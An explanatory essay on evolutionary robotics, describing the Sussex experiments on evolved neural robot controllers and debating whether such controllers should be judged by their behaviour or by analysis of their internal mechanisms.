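# Judging evolved robot controllers by their behaviour or by their internal mechanisms

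## What is an evolved controller, and how is it selected?

A robot's controller is the part that turns its sensor signals into motor commands. It can be a program, a neural network or an electronic circuit, and engineers usually design it by hand. In evolutionary robotics, a field that took shape in the early 1990s, the experimenter instead has a computer generate a batch of random controllers, tests each one in a robot, and makes altered copies of those that produce better behaviour. After many rounds of testing and copying, the result is an evolved controller, which may do its job very well even though nobody can readily explain how it works.

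One can judge such a controller by watching what the robot does, or by examining the controller's internal mechanisms to find out why the robot does it. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) suggested in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* that watching may be enough. Whether they were right depends partly on what the selection process measures.

Harvey and colleagues evolved controllers because designing them becomes unmanageable as modules are added. A robot's modules affect one another both directly and through the surroundings, since one module can move the robot and so change what another senses. They argued that the difficulty of design can therefore grow with the number of possible interactions between modules, which rises much faster than the number of modules. Going from ten modules to twenty, for example, raises the number of pairs that might interfere with each other from 45 to 190.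 In their view, artificial evolution avoids this problem because it needs a score for the task but no assumptions about how the controller should do it.

### The evolutionary loop

The loop works on genotypes, which are strings of symbols that each encode one candidate controller. The current set of genotypes is called the population. The first population is usually random, so most of its members are useless.

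The 2015 review *Evolutionary robotics* describes four steps for scoring a genotype. A program decodes the genotype into a controller, puts the robot in its environment, lets it run for a while and observes what it does, and computes a number from those observations. A single run from a given starting state is called a trial, and the formula used to compute the number is called the fitness function.

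The algorithm then picks parents from the population, and is more likely to pick genotypes that scored higher. Recombination, or crossover, joins a stretch of one parent's string to a stretch of the other's. Mutation changes a few symbols at random. The new strings form the next generation, and the cycle of scoring and breeding repeats for a set number of generations or until some controller is good enough.

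Many of the random changes make a controller worse. The loop still improves controllers because children resemble their parents, so a change that raises the score tends to spread through later generations, and further changes build on it. Selection depends only on the score, so two controllers with equal scores are equally likely to leave offspring, even if a person could explain one of them in a sentence and couldn't explain the other at all.

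### A robot in a round room

A University of Sussex experiment from 1992–93 is simple enough to follow in detail. *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, 1993) describes a simulated robot modelled on a real one in the university's engineering department. The robot is a cylinder with two driven wheels and a trailing castor. Each wheel can stand still or turn at half or full speed in either direction, so the robot can drive straight, curve or spin on the spot. Two bumpers and four whiskers register touch as on or off, and two light sensors each report a single brightness value. The robot is alone in a circular arena with black walls, a white floor and a white ceiling, and its task is to get to the centre and stay there.

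A sensor that faces a nearby wall picks up mostly black, while one that points across the room picks up more of the floor and ceiling. No sensor measures position directly, but brightness therefore carries some information about where the robot is and which way it is facing.

Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *General visual robot controller networks via artificial evolution*, give the fitness function:

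E = Σₜ exp(−s |r(t)|²)

Here r(t) is the vector from the robot's position to the centre of the arena at timestep t, |r(t)| is its length, and s is a positive constant that sets how steeply the reward falls with distance. The robot receives 1 for a timestep at the exact centre, where the exponent is zero, and almost nothing beside the wall. The sum runs over the whole trial.

Each trial lasts 100 timesteps and starts the robot near the wall, at a random position and heading. A robot that spent the whole trial at the centre would score 100, but getting there takes time, so the practical maximum is about 75 to 85, depending on the start and on noise. A robot that never moved would score less than one, according to Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1992), in *Incremental Evolution of Neural Network Architectures for Adaptive Behaviour*.

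The formula rewards a robot only for being near the centre and has no term for brightness, touch or energy use. A typical successful robot drives to the middle and then spins on the spot until time runs out. The spinning would waste battery power, but it doesn't lower the robot's score.

The formula also does not reward using one sense over another, and the Sussex group used it to evolve robots with and without light sensors. In *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993) gave some robots only the bumpers and whiskers, and evolved their controllers in populations of 100. After about 20 generations, the fittest controller drove its robot in a wide circle and turned it sharply away from the wall on contact. After about 70, the fittest alternated between circling and driving straight, and scored more reliably. Robots with light sensors,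 evolved under the same function, headed almost straight for the centre and stayed there. Brightness correlated with position, so controllers that used the light sensors to exploit this correlation scored higher.

*Evolving Visually Guided Robots* (Cliff, Husbands and Harvey, 1992) reports earlier experiments that tried three fitness functions on robots that had to roam an arena without hitting the wall. The first counted only the distance travelled. The second multiplied that distance by the total brightness at the two light sensors, which directly rewarded bright input. The third multiplied the distance by a bell-shaped reward for being near the centre. Robots evolved to steer by sight under the first and third functions. Under the second, the dominant behaviour was driving in tight circles with one motor fully on and the other off, which kept the robot moving and its sensors mostly in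 the light. These were small preliminary runs, with populations of 40, and they hardly establish a rule, but they do show that one cannot infer a controller's mechanism from the fitness function that selected it.

### The scale of the search

For the centre-finding task with vision, a population of 60 genotypes evolved for 100 generations. Each genotype's fitness was its worst score in eight trials. One population therefore required 48,000 trials, or 4.8 million robot timesteps.

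Cliff and colleagues used a selection scheme that strongly favoured the fittest genotypes. They ranked the genotypes by fitness and gave the top one an expected 7.75 contributions to the next generation, compared with one for an average member. They also copied the best genotype unchanged into each new generation, so that harmful mutations could not eliminate it. The mutation rate was low, at an expected 0.9 bits per genotype.

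Even so, when the group evolved populations in batches of eight, each from its own random start, typically three to five improved only moderately on their initial random networks. The rest came close to the maximum. An evolved controller that gets examined has therefore been selected a second time, by the experimenters, who took the best genotype from the best populations.

### What the experimenters fixed and what they left open

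"No assumptions about the means" is only loosely true, because the Sussex experimenters chose the task score, the trial conditions, the robot's body, the number of its sensors and the kind of parts a controller could contain. Those parts were simple artificial neurons, or units, which passed values between 0 and 1 along one-way links. A controller had eight input units, one for each sensor, and four output units, two for each motor. The difference between a motor's two outputs set the speed and direction of its wheel. Any other units, called hidden units, sat between the sensors and motors.

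A unit has two separate channels, one for excitation and one for inhibition. Husbands and colleagues describe its operation roughly as follows.

- The unit adds up its excitatory inputs. Call the sum x.
- It adds a random number n, drawn evenly from between −0.1 and 0.1.
- Its excitatory output is (x + n)/2, clipped so that it never falls below 0 or rises above 1.
- If x exceeds 0.75, the unit also sends a signal along any veto links it has.
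- If a veto reaches the unit from elsewhere, its excitatory output drops to 0. It can still veto other units.

If a unit receives 1.0 from one neighbour and 0.4 from another, its total input is 1.4. It passes on about 0.7, give or take 0.05 for noise, and because 1.4 is above 0.75, it also silences every unit its veto links lead to. The experimenters added the noise deliberately because they expected any physical version of the circuit to be noisy and thought noise might give the network useful dynamics.

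Evolution could change which unit connected to which, whether a link excited or vetoed, and how many hidden units there were, but every link had the same strength and short delay, and every unit had the same thresholds. Links could also run backwards or from a unit to itself, which made the networks recurrent, meaning that their output depended on past as well as current sensor input. A second, short part of the genotype set the direction of the two light sensors and the width of their view, with 16 options for each angle, so the sensors evolved along with the network.

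Each unit's description in the string began with a marker, followed by a list of the unit's links, each written as a type and a jump to another unit. Because of how the jumps worked, recombining two valid networks always gave another valid network, though not necessarily a good one. The string could also change in length. The first networks had one or two hidden units, and a longer string with an extra unit or link would generally persist only if it scored better. Harvey had developed this variable-length scheme, SAGA (species adaptation genetic algorithm), so that evolution could start with small networks and enlarge them gradually.

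Researchers disagreed at the time about using such low-level parts. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had proposed evolving programs in a high-level language instead. Harvey and colleagues objected that a high-level language builds its designer's prejudices into the search and restricts what evolution can reach. Low-level parts left more of the design to evolution. Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) summed up the arena work in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* by writing that they had specified "what the robots should do, but not how the controllers work".

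### Trials in simulation and trials on hardware

All the arena scores above come from simulation. A computer calculated how the robot would move and collide, with noise added, and worked out what each light sensor would register by tracing 16 rays of light through the virtual room. A physical robot with the same controller might not have found the centre. The loss of performance when a controller moves from simulation to a real machine is called the reality gap.

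The usual reason for simulating is speed. According to *Evolutionary robotics*, a physical robot can realistically get through only a few hundred evaluations, because trials can't run faster than real time and the hardware wears out. The Sussex arena experiment needed 6,000 evaluations of eight trials each. But its simulation took about 24 hours for one population on a workstation of the day, which Cliff and colleagues said was significantly slower than real time. They were unwilling to speed it up by making it less realistic.

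So they built a machine that did not need simulation. A small camera hangs from an overhead frame and points down at a tilted mirror, and motors carry the camera and mirror together through a miniature environment. The mirror and the touch sensors around it serve as the robot's body, while the control network runs on a computer to one side. *Seeing The Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) reports evolving networks and visual sampling together on this equipment, for simple visually guided tasks in the real world. The frame also makes scoring easier. A fitness function like the one for the arena needs the robot's exact position at every timestep, which the robot's own sensors do not supply. A simulation already contains that position, but on hardware it has to be measured, and the frame's motors made that automatic.

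Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008) found in *Evolutionary Robotics* that in most applications to real robots, researchers evolved controllers in simulation, then downloaded them to the robot to check them. In a minority, the whole process ran on the robot. Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada did this in 1994 with Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across, which learned to avoid obstacles without human intervention.

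### Watching the robot and opening the controller

Scoring a trial, whether in simulation or on a physical robot, is a form of behavioural assessment, which means judging a controller by what the robot does, without reference to its inner workings. The fitness function reduces the whole trial to one number. An experimenter can assess the finished controller's behaviour further, for instance by running it from new starting points or plotting the robot's path.

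Mechanism analysis explains how the controller's parts, the robot's body and its surroundings together produce the behaviour. It requires different evidence from judging the behaviour itself. Cliff and colleagues began with the wiring diagram and deleted units that could have no effect, such as one with no outgoing links. They recorded the activity of the remaining units during a run and discarded those that stayed inactive. Then they switched off the noise inside the units, which biologists cannot do in an animal, and followed the signals from the light sensors to the wheels. They compared the work to neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems generate animal behaviour. The analysis showed that two of their best controllers, C1 and C2, behaved similarly but worked on markedly different principles.

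In July 1992 the three researchers thought such analysis might be unnecessary. By December they were describing it as an essential step away from treating evolved networks as "magical black boxes". The analysis came after selection had ended and had no influence on which controllers survived.

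## Why is the inside of an evolved controller hard to read?

Engineers who build a controller by hand usually give each part one job and keep the parts separate, because somebody will have to repair or extend it later. The Sussex robot had to reach the centre of an arena, and the fitness function rewarded only its position, so tidy wiring brought no advantage unless it improved the driving. A search like this will presumably find untidy networks most of the time, because there are so many more of them.

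### Parts that do nothing

Harvey and colleagues published the wiring diagram of one early network, which controlled a robot scored on the area its path enclosed. They compared the diagram to a bowl of spaghetti and blamed the tangle partly on the fitness function, which did not penalise unnecessary links.

Such links arise and survive quite easily. If a mutation adds a link to a unit whose output never reaches a motor, the robot drives and scores as before. Reproduction copies the useless link along with the useful ones beside it on the genotype until another mutation happens to delete it. Harvey's practice of starting with tiny networks and letting them grow slowly limits the number of units, but it doesn't remove idle links between existing units. The group expected more concise networks if the fitness function penalised each link.

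Idle parts are fairly easy to prune. Husbands and colleagues studied the touch-only controller from about generation 20, which drove its robot in a wide circle. They reduced its wiring diagram from 14 units to nine, in the same way as the diagrams of C1 and C2. The nine units are enough to explain the circling and the turn that follows a touch on the back bumper or front right whisker. They left out similar circuits for the other touch sensors to keep the diagram simple. But even nine units can be hard to follow if they feed back into one another.

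### Loops, and a unit that keeps itself on

In a network without loops, signals travel one way, from sensors to motors. A reader can start with the sensor values, work out each unit's output once and arrive at the motor commands. Apart from noise, the same sensor values always give the same commands. In a network with loops, a unit's input includes its own or its neighbours' output from a moment ago, so the reader can't work out the commands from the current sensor values alone. The same values can lead to different commands, depending on what happened before.

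Some tasks make loops hard to avoid. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* describes simulated creatures that must catch small moving blocks and avoid large ones. In principle, they can tell a block's size from one sensor reading, but they need readings from at least two moments to tell which way it is moving. A network with only four hidden elements and no feedback loops can combine readings from only a limited number of moments. The paper therefore predicts that tasks requiring more memory will favour more integrated networks.

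The touch-only robot needed loops for a more basic reason. Its whiskers and bumpers register nothing away from the wall, so the signal that drives the wheels has to come from within the network. In nearly all the successful networks that Husbands and colleagues studied, that signal came from a unit with three or more excitatory feedback loops, which they called a generator unit.

Each unit in these networks adds up its inputs and passes on half the total. If three links carry a unit's output back to its own input, an output of 0.2 returns as 0.6 and becomes 0.3 on the next cycle. The signal grows by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 each time round. Husbands and colleagues call this factor k and describe the unit by the equation

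O(t) = k [O(t−1) + n(t)]

where O(t) is the unit's output at network cycle t and n(t) is random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The output cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1.

When the unit starts at zero and receives nothing from the sensors, the noise does not cancel out, even though it averages zero. A negative value leaves the output at zero, but the loops amplify a positive one. An output of 0.05 would reach the maximum in eight cycles even without further noise. The group calculated that a unit with three loops is almost certain to reach full output within 40 cycles, the smallest number of cycles the network runs in one robot timestep.

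To stay at full output, the unit must withstand the worst noise it can receive. If the output is 1 and the noise is −0.1, the next output is k × 0.9, which has to be more than 1. So k must exceed 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11. Three loops give 1.5 and pass easily, while two give 1.0 and fail. (The equation amplifies the noise as much as the signal. In the actual unit the noise enters once and is simply halved, so the margin is a little wider than this.)

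Each of the three links is an ordinary excitatory link, so the unit can't be identified as a power source from any one of them. A power source can also be spread across several units. Husbands and colleagues showed that two units exciting each other have the same properties as one unit exciting itself, and that the same is true of loops of any length.

The rest of the controller is quite easy to follow once you know about generators. Unit 12 is a generator, and it runs the right motor at full speed forwards. It also sends its output of 1.0 to unit 10, which halves it and runs the left motor at half speed, so the robot drives in a circle. When the back bumper or front right whisker touches the wall, a veto silences unit 10 while unit 11 puts the left motor into full reverse. Meanwhile, unit 9 vetoes unit 12, which stops the right motor, and the robot turns sharply away. After the contact ends,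 noise restarts unit 12 and the robot circles again.

### Noise as a working part

By about generation 70, the fittest controller in the same population alternated between circling and driving straight. The circuits for turning away from the wall were still there, but unit 8 had replaced unit 12 as a generator. Unit 8 relied on two feedback loops with unit 12, one with unit 10, and inputs from elsewhere in the network.

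Unit 8 keeps unit 10 at about 0.5, so the left motor still runs at half speed. The right motor depends on unit 12, which receives about 1.0 from unit 8, 0.25 from unit 5 and 0.1 from unit 6. These add up to 1.35, and half of that is roughly 0.67, which is also the boundary between half speed and full speed for the motor. Noise makes the output of unit 12 vary between 0.55 and 0.79, so it keeps crossing the boundary. The robot circles when the output is above the boundary, because the right wheel turns faster than the left, and goes straight when it is below, because both wheels turn at half speed.

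Husbands and colleagues called this a "tightly tuned oscillator" and thought it would have been difficult to design by hand. Its switching follows a random walk, so it has no regular rhythm. The wiring diagram doesn't show the tuning, because the three links into unit 12 look like any others. The tuning depends on their sum happening to fall next to a motor threshold. By the same arithmetic, the output would centre on about 0.55 without the contribution from unit 5, and the robot would seldom if ever circle.

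The noise causes a further difficulty, because an analyst would normally remove it. The Sussex group switched off the internal noise when they traced the signals in C1 and C2, which made those controllers easier to follow. Switching it off in the touch-only controller would have removed the mechanism, because unit 12 would have settled on one side of the boundary and stayed there.

Unit 12 also shows that labelling a part by its job can be misleading. Over fifty generations it changed from the robot's main source of drive to a randomly varying switch, while still controlling the same motor. A designer who wanted a switch would probably have added one, but evolution can only alter existing parts or add new ones by chance, and it keeps whatever scores well.

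Even so, Husbands and colleagues concluded that one can understand such networks by combining mathematics with careful reading of activity plots. It helped that the networks were tiny and that they could record everything in simulation.

### Memory in the robot's position

A complete record of the network may still leave out part of the mechanism. Beer and Williams (2015), in *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents*, analysed a simulated agent that evolved to compare the sizes of two objects. The objects fall one after the other, and the agent has to catch or avoid the second depending on which is larger, so it needs some memory of the first object's size. According to Candadai (2021), in *Information theoretic analysis of computational models*, Beer and Williams found that the agent kept this information in its own position and had no explicit store inside the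 network.

Candadai describes a related 2008 study by Paul Williams and colleagues, in which some agents moved away from the first object, far enough for their position to indicate its size. To test this, the researchers measured mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. These agents' positions carried nearly perfect information about the object's size. An analyst who recorded only the network might conclude that the memory of the size had been lost.

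Other agents in that study compared the objects about equally well without this strategy, so we can't tell from an agent's score whether it uses it. Beer (2003) had already argued in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* that an agent's body and surroundings can affect its behaviour as much as its brain does.

Even simple evolved controllers can be opaque in this way. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, point out that evolved controllers often have surprisingly simple solutions, which rely on regularities in the way a robot and its environment interact. A robot that Harvey, Husbands and Cliff evolved to tell shapes apart did so by checking whether two well-placed light receptors were active together. Another robot found a hidden location about as well as trained rats did, using no map, only simple sequences of movements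 suited to the geometry of the enclosure. Both controllers have very little circuitry to untangle, but an outside observer often cannot guess which feature of the surroundings matters, and the network contains no label for it. It can also be hard to guess which physical properties of the hardware matter, as Adrian Thompson found with a circuit he evolved on a reconfigurable chip.

The wiring can also suggest too many mechanisms or too few. Candadai cites models of how the roundworm *C. elegans* steers by salt concentration. Their network parameters differed widely, but information about changes in concentration flowed through all the evolved models in a similar pattern. Someone who compared only the parameters would have seen many unrelated solutions. In another study, a single network with fixed parameters behaved as several different functional networks, depending on the situation researchers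 placed it in.

### Is evolution the cause?

Most neural networks today get their connection strengths, or weights, from gradient descent rather than evolution. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. These networks are also hard to read. One that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello relied on many narrow, local rules, where a human player would use a few general ones.

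In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) cite that case and ask whether good performance implies good internal structure. They compared some evolved networks with gradient-trained networks that produced the same output, and the evolved ones were much tidier internally.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents and received a new set of altered offspring. Visitors could also publish images for others to continue breeding. The site set no overall target, so Kumar and colleagues call the search open-ended. Each image was produced by a small network that took the coordinates of a pixel and returned its colour. The picture therefore shows the network's behaviour over its whole range of inputs, which nobody could show for a robot controller with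 a history and a moving body. The activity of every hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture, to show how the network builds up its output.

Kumar and colleagues chose images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They converted the evolved network behind each image into a standard layered form that performed the same computation. They then took a network of the same form with random weights and trained it to reproduce the image, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The trained networks produced images that looked the same as the originals.

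The evolved skull network and its trained copy differ greatly inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and distinct units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the two sides do not become symmetric until the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network changed the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink, whereas changing single weights in the copy produced meaningless distortions. Varying many weights together in random directions gave the same contrast, so it was not just a result of looking at the wrong units.

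They call the structure of the trained copies a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that several disconnected pieces of a network handle one regularity, such as the match between left and right. "Entangled" means that pieces that should be independent interfere with one another. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) puts the distinction in causal terms: two representations can be equivalent when judged only by their output, yet differ when someone intervenes on them.

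This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three pictures, and none of the networks had loops or a body. People also did the selecting, and because people tend to like symmetry, Picbreeder's visitors may have unintentionally bred tidy structure into the networks. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull. The evolved networks also started small and grew, while the trained copies were full size from the start. Because the two groups differed in several ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

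A 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley helps separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the open-ended search. They used the same evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder, but with finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no people guiding the search. The evolved networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. This only hints at fracture, since a network can have extra parts without being fractured, but Kumar and colleagues take it to mean that the open-ended search may matter more than the algorithm. They expect fracture in evolutionary algorithms too, especially those that optimise for a single fixed objective.

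Mutation and selection alone therefore don't make a network unreadable, since Picbreeder used both. A more likely cause is selection for a fixed result regardless of how the network produces it, a feature that training by gradient descent usually shares. The idle links arise more specifically because mutation can add parts and the fitness function doesn't penalize them.

Evolved controllers can come to rely on noise, bodies and surroundings because anything that affects the score can become part of the mechanism. As Candadai explains, an evolutionary algorithm needs only some measure of performance, which doesn't have to be a smooth function of the weights. Experimenters can therefore test a whole robot without having an equation for every bump and slip. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller from rewards, can also exploit a robot's surroundings in this way. The Sussex experiments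 combined a fixed score with free links, unrestricted loops and noise in every unit, so their controllers were unlikely to be easy to read.

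## Why judge an evolved controller by what it does?

In July 1992, Harvey and colleagues in the Sussex group warned that networks with loops and time delays, like their own, are harder to analyse than ordinary one-way networks. They suggested that when a network is evolved, "it may not be necessary to analyse how it works", because one should be able to assess how good the resulting behaviour is instead.

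They gave this idea a single sentence, and their reasons for it appear in different parts of the paper. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A robot's parts and surroundings affect one another in too many ways for a designer to foresee, and the problem gets worse as robots become more capable.
2. Artificial evolution avoids the problem, because it needs only a score for the robot's behaviour.
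3. Evolution should work with the simplest possible parts, since these leave it the widest choice of controllers.
4. Networks built from such parts are hard to analyse.
5. It may therefore be enough to judge the controllers by their behaviour.

The difficulty of analysis doesn't by itself make analysis unnecessary. It looks unnecessary because evolution manages without it.

### Too many interactions to foresee

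Engineers usually divide a complicated system into nearly separate parts with a few well-defined connections. Roboticists traditionally divided a controller into perception, planning and action, and worked on each separately. Brooks divided it by behaviour instead. He wired each simple behaviour from sensors to motors, debugged it, and then added more complex behaviours in layers that could suppress the earlier ones. Harvey and colleagues expected even this approach to reach its limits soon. They thought it left the designer with either a planning problem too large to compute or a creative act that nobody could turn into a method.

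If we count only pairs of modules, the problem grows roughly with the square of the number of modules. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, describe the growth as exponential, which is right if any group of modules can interact in its own way. With n modules there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, which makes 1,013 groups for ten modules and over a million for twenty. Most of those groups presumably have no joint effect that matters, so the difficulty probably grows at a rate somewhere between the two.

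This part of the argument was a forecast, and the group soon softened it. A section of the 1992 paper is headed "Interesting robots are too difficult to design". In a longer 1993 version, Cliff and colleagues changed "are" to "may be" and added that they did not want to rule out manual design entirely. The weaker claim is still a good reason to try evolution, but it allows that someone could design an equally good controller and understand it.

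### A score in place of a design

Evolving a controller doesn't require foreseeing interactions, because each trial already includes them. If two modules interfere with each other, the robot scores badly and leaves fewer offspring. Harvey and colleagues pointed to natural evolution as proof that this approach can work, given enough resources. Their one condition was that the fitness function must reward the desired behaviour, directly or indirectly.

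Judging how well a robot has done a task is often much easier than specifying how it should do it. In 1997 Husbands and colleagues called this an implicit assumption of their field, and reported that opinion was divided on whether it would hold for harder tasks. They thought experimenters could set up some tasks as survival tests. For example, experimenters don't have to define good foraging if only robots that keep themselves supplied with energy can breed.

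Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003), in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, are more sceptical, arguing that evolution moves the difficulty from the controller to the fitness function. Their example is a task in which a robot must find out early on whether to approach a light or avoid it, then act accordingly. Yamauchi and Beer first tackled the task with a modular controller whose structure they chose by hand. Tuci, Harvey and Quinn later left the structure to evolution and got much better results. But to break the symmetry between approaching the light and avoiding it, they had to reward approaching more, even though each was correct half the time.

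Tuci and colleagues did not have to know how the finished network would work, so the example supports the claim that scoring behaviour can replace designing the controller. It also shows that a score based on a plain description of the task may not be good enough.

### The dispute with Brooks over building blocks

Brooks presented a rival proposal, *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, at a 1991 conference in Paris. He wanted to use genetic programming, John Koza's technique of mutating and recombining computer programs, on programs written in a new high-level language called GEN. A compiler would translate these into Brooks's existing Behavior Language, and then into instructions for the robot. A Behavior Language program describes a network of finite state machines, each of which is always in one of a limited number of states and switches between them according to fixed rules.

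Brooks planned to keep the search small by evolving the program in stages. He also wanted to evolve repeated structures only once so that, for example, a controller for one leg could be used for all six. According to Harvey and colleagues, the proposal avoided the common problem that some evolved programs never finish running, but they still had two broad objections to it.

One objection was that programming encourages people to think of a controller as taking a snapshot of the sensors and computing a set of motor commands. They preferred to think of the robot and its surroundings as two changing systems that continually disturb each other. This objection is weak against Brooks in particular, because his language included time delays, and by 1993 Cliff and colleagues accepted that a GEN program was functionally equivalent to the kind of network they favoured.

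The remaining disagreement was about how evolution would move through the possibilities. Biologists and computer scientists often picture these as a landscape, where each genotype is a place, its neighbours are one mutation away, and height represents fitness. Evolution climbs most easily when neighbouring places have similar heights. Harvey and colleagues expected a high-level language to produce a coarser landscape with "steeper precipices", because a small change to a high-level program can replace one whole behaviour with another. They had some evidence that the shape of the landscape matters. In simulations that evolved polynomial formulas to link sensors to motors, the landscape had so little structure, except in small cases, that evolution degenerated into random search.

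Cliff and colleagues also thought that noise would smooth the fitness landscape. Noise is easy to justify in a simulated neuron, but it is unclear what it would represent in a high-level instruction. They added to the complaint about designers' prejudices, arguing that high-level languages are useful to programmers because people need a constrained framework, which evolution can do without.

In their 1992 experiments, Harvey and colleagues used 40 genotypes and 50 generations to evolve robots that wandered around a simulated office, driving straight at full speed in open space and turning when they met an obstacle. Evolution can therefore build working controllers from low-level parts without a vast population or a huge number of generations. The experiments don't show whether low-level parts work better than GEN, because the group didn't evolve GEN programs for the same task.

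Later work weakened the case against high-level programs somewhat. In 1993 Craig Reynolds used genetic programming to evolve programs that steered a simulated vehicle around obstacles, and found that slight changes or noise easily upset them. When he added noise to the trials, only compact and robust programs survived. In that case at least, the fragility seems to have come from the lack of noise in the original trials rather than from the use of programs. By 1997 Husbands and colleagues had also developed NCAGE, a programming language for genotypes, with subroutines that could specify a structure once and use it many times. Its basic parts were still artificial neurons, but it met the need for repetition that Brooks had seen.

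The argument depends heavily on the preference for the lowest-level parts, which is probably its weakest point. If evolution did just as well with parts people can understand, there would be much less reason to give up on analysis.

### "No short-cut recipe"

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had already argued, more generally, that it is much easier to invent a machine than to watch one and work out what is inside it. He called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. His 1984 book *Vehicles* illustrates it with a series of imaginary machines, starting with little more than a sensor wired to a motor, whose behaviour can look like fear or aggression. Cliff and colleagues described the two light sensors on their own robot as close in spirit to his vehicles.

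Braitenberg's law applies only partly to evolved controllers. A person who invents a machine knows how it works, but nobody gains that knowledge when a controller evolves, so analysis is the only way to get it. However, Braitenberg was writing about an observer who sees only the behaviour. Someone analysing a simulated controller can also record every unit inside it, which makes the analysis much easier.

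Without the analysis, though, evolution has to run trials that a designer could sometimes avoid by thinking. Harvey and colleagues called their approach "no short-cut recipe" because a controller's complexity has to come from a history of interactions with its world, and a more complex controller needs a longer history.

In *In Praise of Evolution and Opacity*, notes for a 2009 workshop on creativity, Harvey roughly estimated that evolution can add at most about one bit of useful information per generation. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and Harvey warned that the estimate had many caveats.) By this estimate, the 100 generations of the arena experiment could have supplied no more than about 100 bits. The Sussex group's camera-and-mirror equipment took about an hour and a half to test a generation of 30 controllers, so 1,000 bits would take at least two months of continuous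 running.

### The "magical black boxes" paper

Cliff and colleagues, who called analysis essential in their December 1992 paper, concluded there that their important achievement was that they had not treated the networks as magic, rather than that they had got a simulated robot to perform its task. A month later, Husbands and colleagues wrote that understanding in detail how the networks produce behaviour was important for developing their research further.

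In 1993, Cliff and colleagues set out the group's two aims. The engineering aim was to build a robot that works in complex, noisy surroundings, and the scientific aim was to propose plausible mechanisms for animal behaviour. An engineer may be satisfied with a controller that does its job, but a biologist who is given an unexplained network that behaves like an insect has to explain both the network and the insect. The group's July remark makes sense as engineering advice, and the later remarks, which seem to reverse it, are mostly about science.

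In 1997, Husbands and colleagues treated building a working robot and understanding its controller as separate aims. They saw no evidence for the complaint that evolved systems would be impossible to understand, and added, "even if they are, so what". They argued that if the robot worked robustly and reliably, an important part of the research would still have succeeded. They admitted that for more complex controllers, analysts might never find a description simple enough to use.

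In the 2009 notes, Harvey goes further and treats opacity as something a machine may need. Harvey distinguishes two levels of description, behaviour and mechanism, and compares them to the two ways of seeing a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Both views are valid, but nobody can hold them at the same time. On this account, a machine that we can credit with creativity or free will must have a mechanism too complex and opaque for its designer to fully understand. Evolution offers a way to build such a machine without that understanding.

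Harvey also argued that people will never fully understand brains. Harvey thought it as absurd to expect humans to understand a brain of 100 billion neurons as to expect the roundworm *C. elegans* to understand its own 302. The comparison isn't very convincing, because people, unlike worms, have instruments, computers and each other's notes, and can often explain something useful about a system without following every part. Even if Harvey is right about human brains, the arena controllers had only about 15 units each, and the group explained them.

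### Producing the next controller

The phrase "may not be necessary" does not specify the purpose of the analysis, which could be to produce a controller, choose between several, or decide whether to trust one in use.

Evolving a working controller doesn't require analysing how it works. Using the camera-and-mirror equipment, Husbands and colleagues started with copies of a single random network, which they had picked because its behaviour looked vaguely interesting, though it could not find a target. In each of two runs, fewer than ten generations of selection produced robots that turned away from a corner without touching the walls, drove straight to a wall covered in white paper, and stopped there.

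Godzik and colleagues object that this doesn't help with the next project, because nobody can build on past experience without understanding the results, "be they successes or failures". The point about failures seems especially fair. Several of the eight arena populations in each batch improved only moderately, and the experimenters could not tell from the low scores alone whether the cause was the fitness function, the sensors or bad luck.

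The best reason to judge a controller by what it does is that people can reuse it without understanding it. Husbands and colleagues took the 12th generation from one of the white-wall runs and continued evolving it with a much narrower target. Within six generations they had a controller that could find the new target and follow it when it moved. They then used the last generation of that run to start a third task, approaching a white triangle while ignoring a rectangle, which took about 15 generations. None of these steps depended on knowing how the earlier networks worked. Godzik and colleagues reuse evolved networks directly, as ready-made behaviours that a higher-level controller can switch between.

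This shows that networks are reusable, but what we learn from analysing a network can be useful where the old network is not. For example, the signal in the generator units must grow by a factor of more than about 1.11 each time round. Suppose an engineer replaces these units, which pass on half their input, with ones that pass on only a third. Three loops now give a factor of 1, which is too low, but four give 1.33, which is enough. An engineer who knows the analysis can add a fourth loop straight away, while one who has only the old network will find that the robot no longer drives reliably and will have to go back to evolving the network.

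Godzik and colleagues were therefore right that black-box evolution leaves out a valuable kind of reuse, but wrong if they meant that it rules out all reuse.

### Choosing between controllers

Judging controllers by behaviour requires a way to combine each controller's scores from several runs. Harvey and colleagues tested two ways on robots that earned points for the area their path enclosed. When they selected robots on their average score, the average was higher, but the worst runs were very poor and erratic. When they selected on the worst score, the worst and average results were much closer together. Selecting on the average might suit someone with many cheap robots, while someone with a single expensive robot might prefer to select on the worst score. The choice depends on what the user wants, so analysing the networks wouldn't settle it.

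A buyer can also consider behaviour that the fitness function ignored. For example, a buyer who cared about battery life could see the arena robots spinning at the centre or measure the power they used.

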